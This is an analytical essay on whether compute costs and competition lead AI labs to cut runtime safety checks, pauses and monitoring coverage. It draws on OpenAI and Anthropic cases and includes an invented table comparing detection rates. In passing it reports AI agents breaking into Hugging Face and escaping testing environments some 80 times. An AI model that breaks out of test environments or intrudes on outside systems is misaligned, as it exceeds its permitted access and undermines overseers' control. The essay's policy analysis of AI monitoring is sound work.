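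Astra's release shows how hard it is to infer a company's motives from dates. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities and slowed its development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the "critical" threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Customers were using it by 11 September. OpenAI may have prepared the safeguards quickly, or commercial pressure may have kept the delay to five weeks.

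Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was so high. Compute was therefore scarce, and any monitoring chips that could also serve customers had an obvious commercial use. OpenAI still widened its monitoring between August and November. This is better evidence of commitment than a promise to absorb the cost, although OpenAI hasn't shown how many customers those chips could have served.

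### Cheaper checks and no pause at Anthropic

Anthropic redesigned its weapons classifiers to reduce their overhead from 23.7% to roughly 1%, which is clear evidence that cost influences checks. It kept the check, and its tests found no sign that the cheaper version gave weaker protection. The case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept running the classifiers at 23.7% overhead if the cheaper designs had failed.

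The cascades that Anthropic and OpenAI use also save compute by running only the least compute-intensive check on most traffic. Whether that amounts to cutting corners depends on how many bad cases the probes miss.

The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that pausing its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. OpenAI announced its first pause days later. Anthropic's position does not show that a check was missing or that cost was the motive, because a company with excellent safeguards has less reason to pause than one that has just discovered a large gap in its monitoring.

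Anthropic also had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, since both companies were heading towards stock market listings. Outsiders could judge whether the argument was right only if they knew how much work Anthropic's monitors covered and how often they failed, which can't be learned from the length of a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, but argued that labs should take as long as they need to meet a safety standard rather than stop for a fixed time.

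### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' written policies take competition into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires for models that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced the current version in April 2025, it said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess its effects. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

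In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it announced plans to revise the framework, much of which dates from 2023. The changes it described would add safeguards, so the clause had not led it to adopt weaker ones in that case.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards and all 90 switch to it, the original safeguards prevent almost no harm but cost as much as before. If only 30 switch, the safeguards still prevent two thirds as much harm as before. So the company would need to know how easily people could switch, as well as what its rival had done.

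A rival's conduct can justify relaxing some misuse filters, but this argument doesn't justify monitoring a company's own agents less for misbehaviour. A monitor that could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face would have been just as useful if every rival had stopped monitoring. Weaker safeguards elsewhere might make monitoring more valuable, because a company's agents could encounter hostile agents from other labs.

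Many failures also fall outside the framework's scope. It defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the Hugging Face breach fell far short of that. For models with "High" hacking ability, the framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use, but that rule doesn't mention smaller evaluations. A company could follow these rules and still leave a damaging gap in its monitoring.

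Competition has had a more visible effect on promises to pause development. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios reports that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

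That argument concerns safety rather than profit, but it also favours continuing to compete. The change therefore shows that competition weakened a commitment, but not that Anthropic dropped any runtime check. Anthropic later called for a global pause, which is consistent with being willing to stop if its rivals do.

OpenAI has described the same problem. Siddiqui reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs in September. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposed shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by the site ai-today.org, OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position and that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. The first shared test would measure how well people can monitor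 a model, but OpenAI hasn't specified what a lab would have to show to pass.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for California's AI safety law to require monitoring during training and evaluation, as well as incident reporting. This would raise costs for any rival that leaves out monitors OpenAI already runs, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to support it. The proposal could still make everyone safer, and the commercial benefit makes OpenAI more likely to keep supporting it.

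The evidence that competition matters is therefore stronger for pauses than for runtime checks. A check can use 1% or 20% as much compute as the work itself, while a pause can stop the work and make a company lose its lead. It makes sense that companies ask rivals to pause with them but often pay for monitoring on their own.

### Safety staff and optional checks

Reports of cuts to safety teams are weak evidence of missing checks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The Next Web also cites reports that OpenAI's head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers left.

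These reports of staff changes don't show that any check was missing or that the changes were meant to save money. Employees leave for many reasons, and a company can move a task to another team without reducing its coverage. Staff changes could weaken monitoring if nobody took over testing monitors or investigating alerts. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the following months, but that doesn't show whether the remaining staff could keep up with the additional alerts.

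Deployers and users also skip checks. Many Claude Code sessions, for example, started without permission checks. Avoiding interruptions is a more plausible reason for skipping manual approvals than token costs, since those approvals use no extra model calls. Some users may also have had other protections, such as a disposable computer on which the agent could do little damage.

A survey of deployers would need to ask what share of their outputs or agent actions they check, and why they don't check the rest. Asking only whether they use safeguards would group a company that checks 1% of its traffic with one that checks everything. A deployer that answers "too expensive" could mean computing fees, staff time or delays to customers, and a cheaper judge model would help only with the fees.

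### What companies don't publish

Few published figures show how much of its AI use a company checks, how well the checks work and how much it spends on them. OpenAI's 20%, for example, covers only the inference the company monitors. Two companies could publish the same overall spending and have very different protection, as this invented example shows.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs monitored | 25% | 100% |
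| Overhead on monitored runs | 20% | 5% |
| Overhead across all runs | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate on monitored runs | 80% | 50% |
| Incidents detected, out of 100 | 20 | 50 |

The example assumes that runs cost about the same and that incidents are spread evenly among them. Company B detects more than twice as many incidents for the same money, but it would look more dangerous if both companies published their totals. A third company that monitored nothing might report no incidents.

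Public incident counts depend partly on how hard a company looks for incidents. EconoTimes reports that California's lawsuit concerns at least 80 escapes by OpenAI's agents from testing environments. That is a serious number, but OpenAI has searched its records at great expense, so the count can't show whether its agents escape more often than those of a company that hasn't looked as hard.

Changes in coverage over time would be more informative. If a company started monitoring far more traffic as soon as a check became cheaper, cost had probably been limiting its coverage. If it reduced coverage when demand for chips rose, without finding a safer substitute, that would be stronger evidence that it was skipping checks because of commercial pressure. Both tests require coverage figures from before and after the change, and the detection and false-alarm rates. A company may reasonably keep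 some of this private because attackers could use a detailed description of unmonitored work, but it could publish totals without identifying the gaps.

Outside assessors could examine the details instead. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Their agreements include protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. With enough access, the assessors could compare the monitored work with the full list of runs. To find out whether cost led to any gaps, they would also need to see which checks staff proposed, which ones managers rejected, and why.
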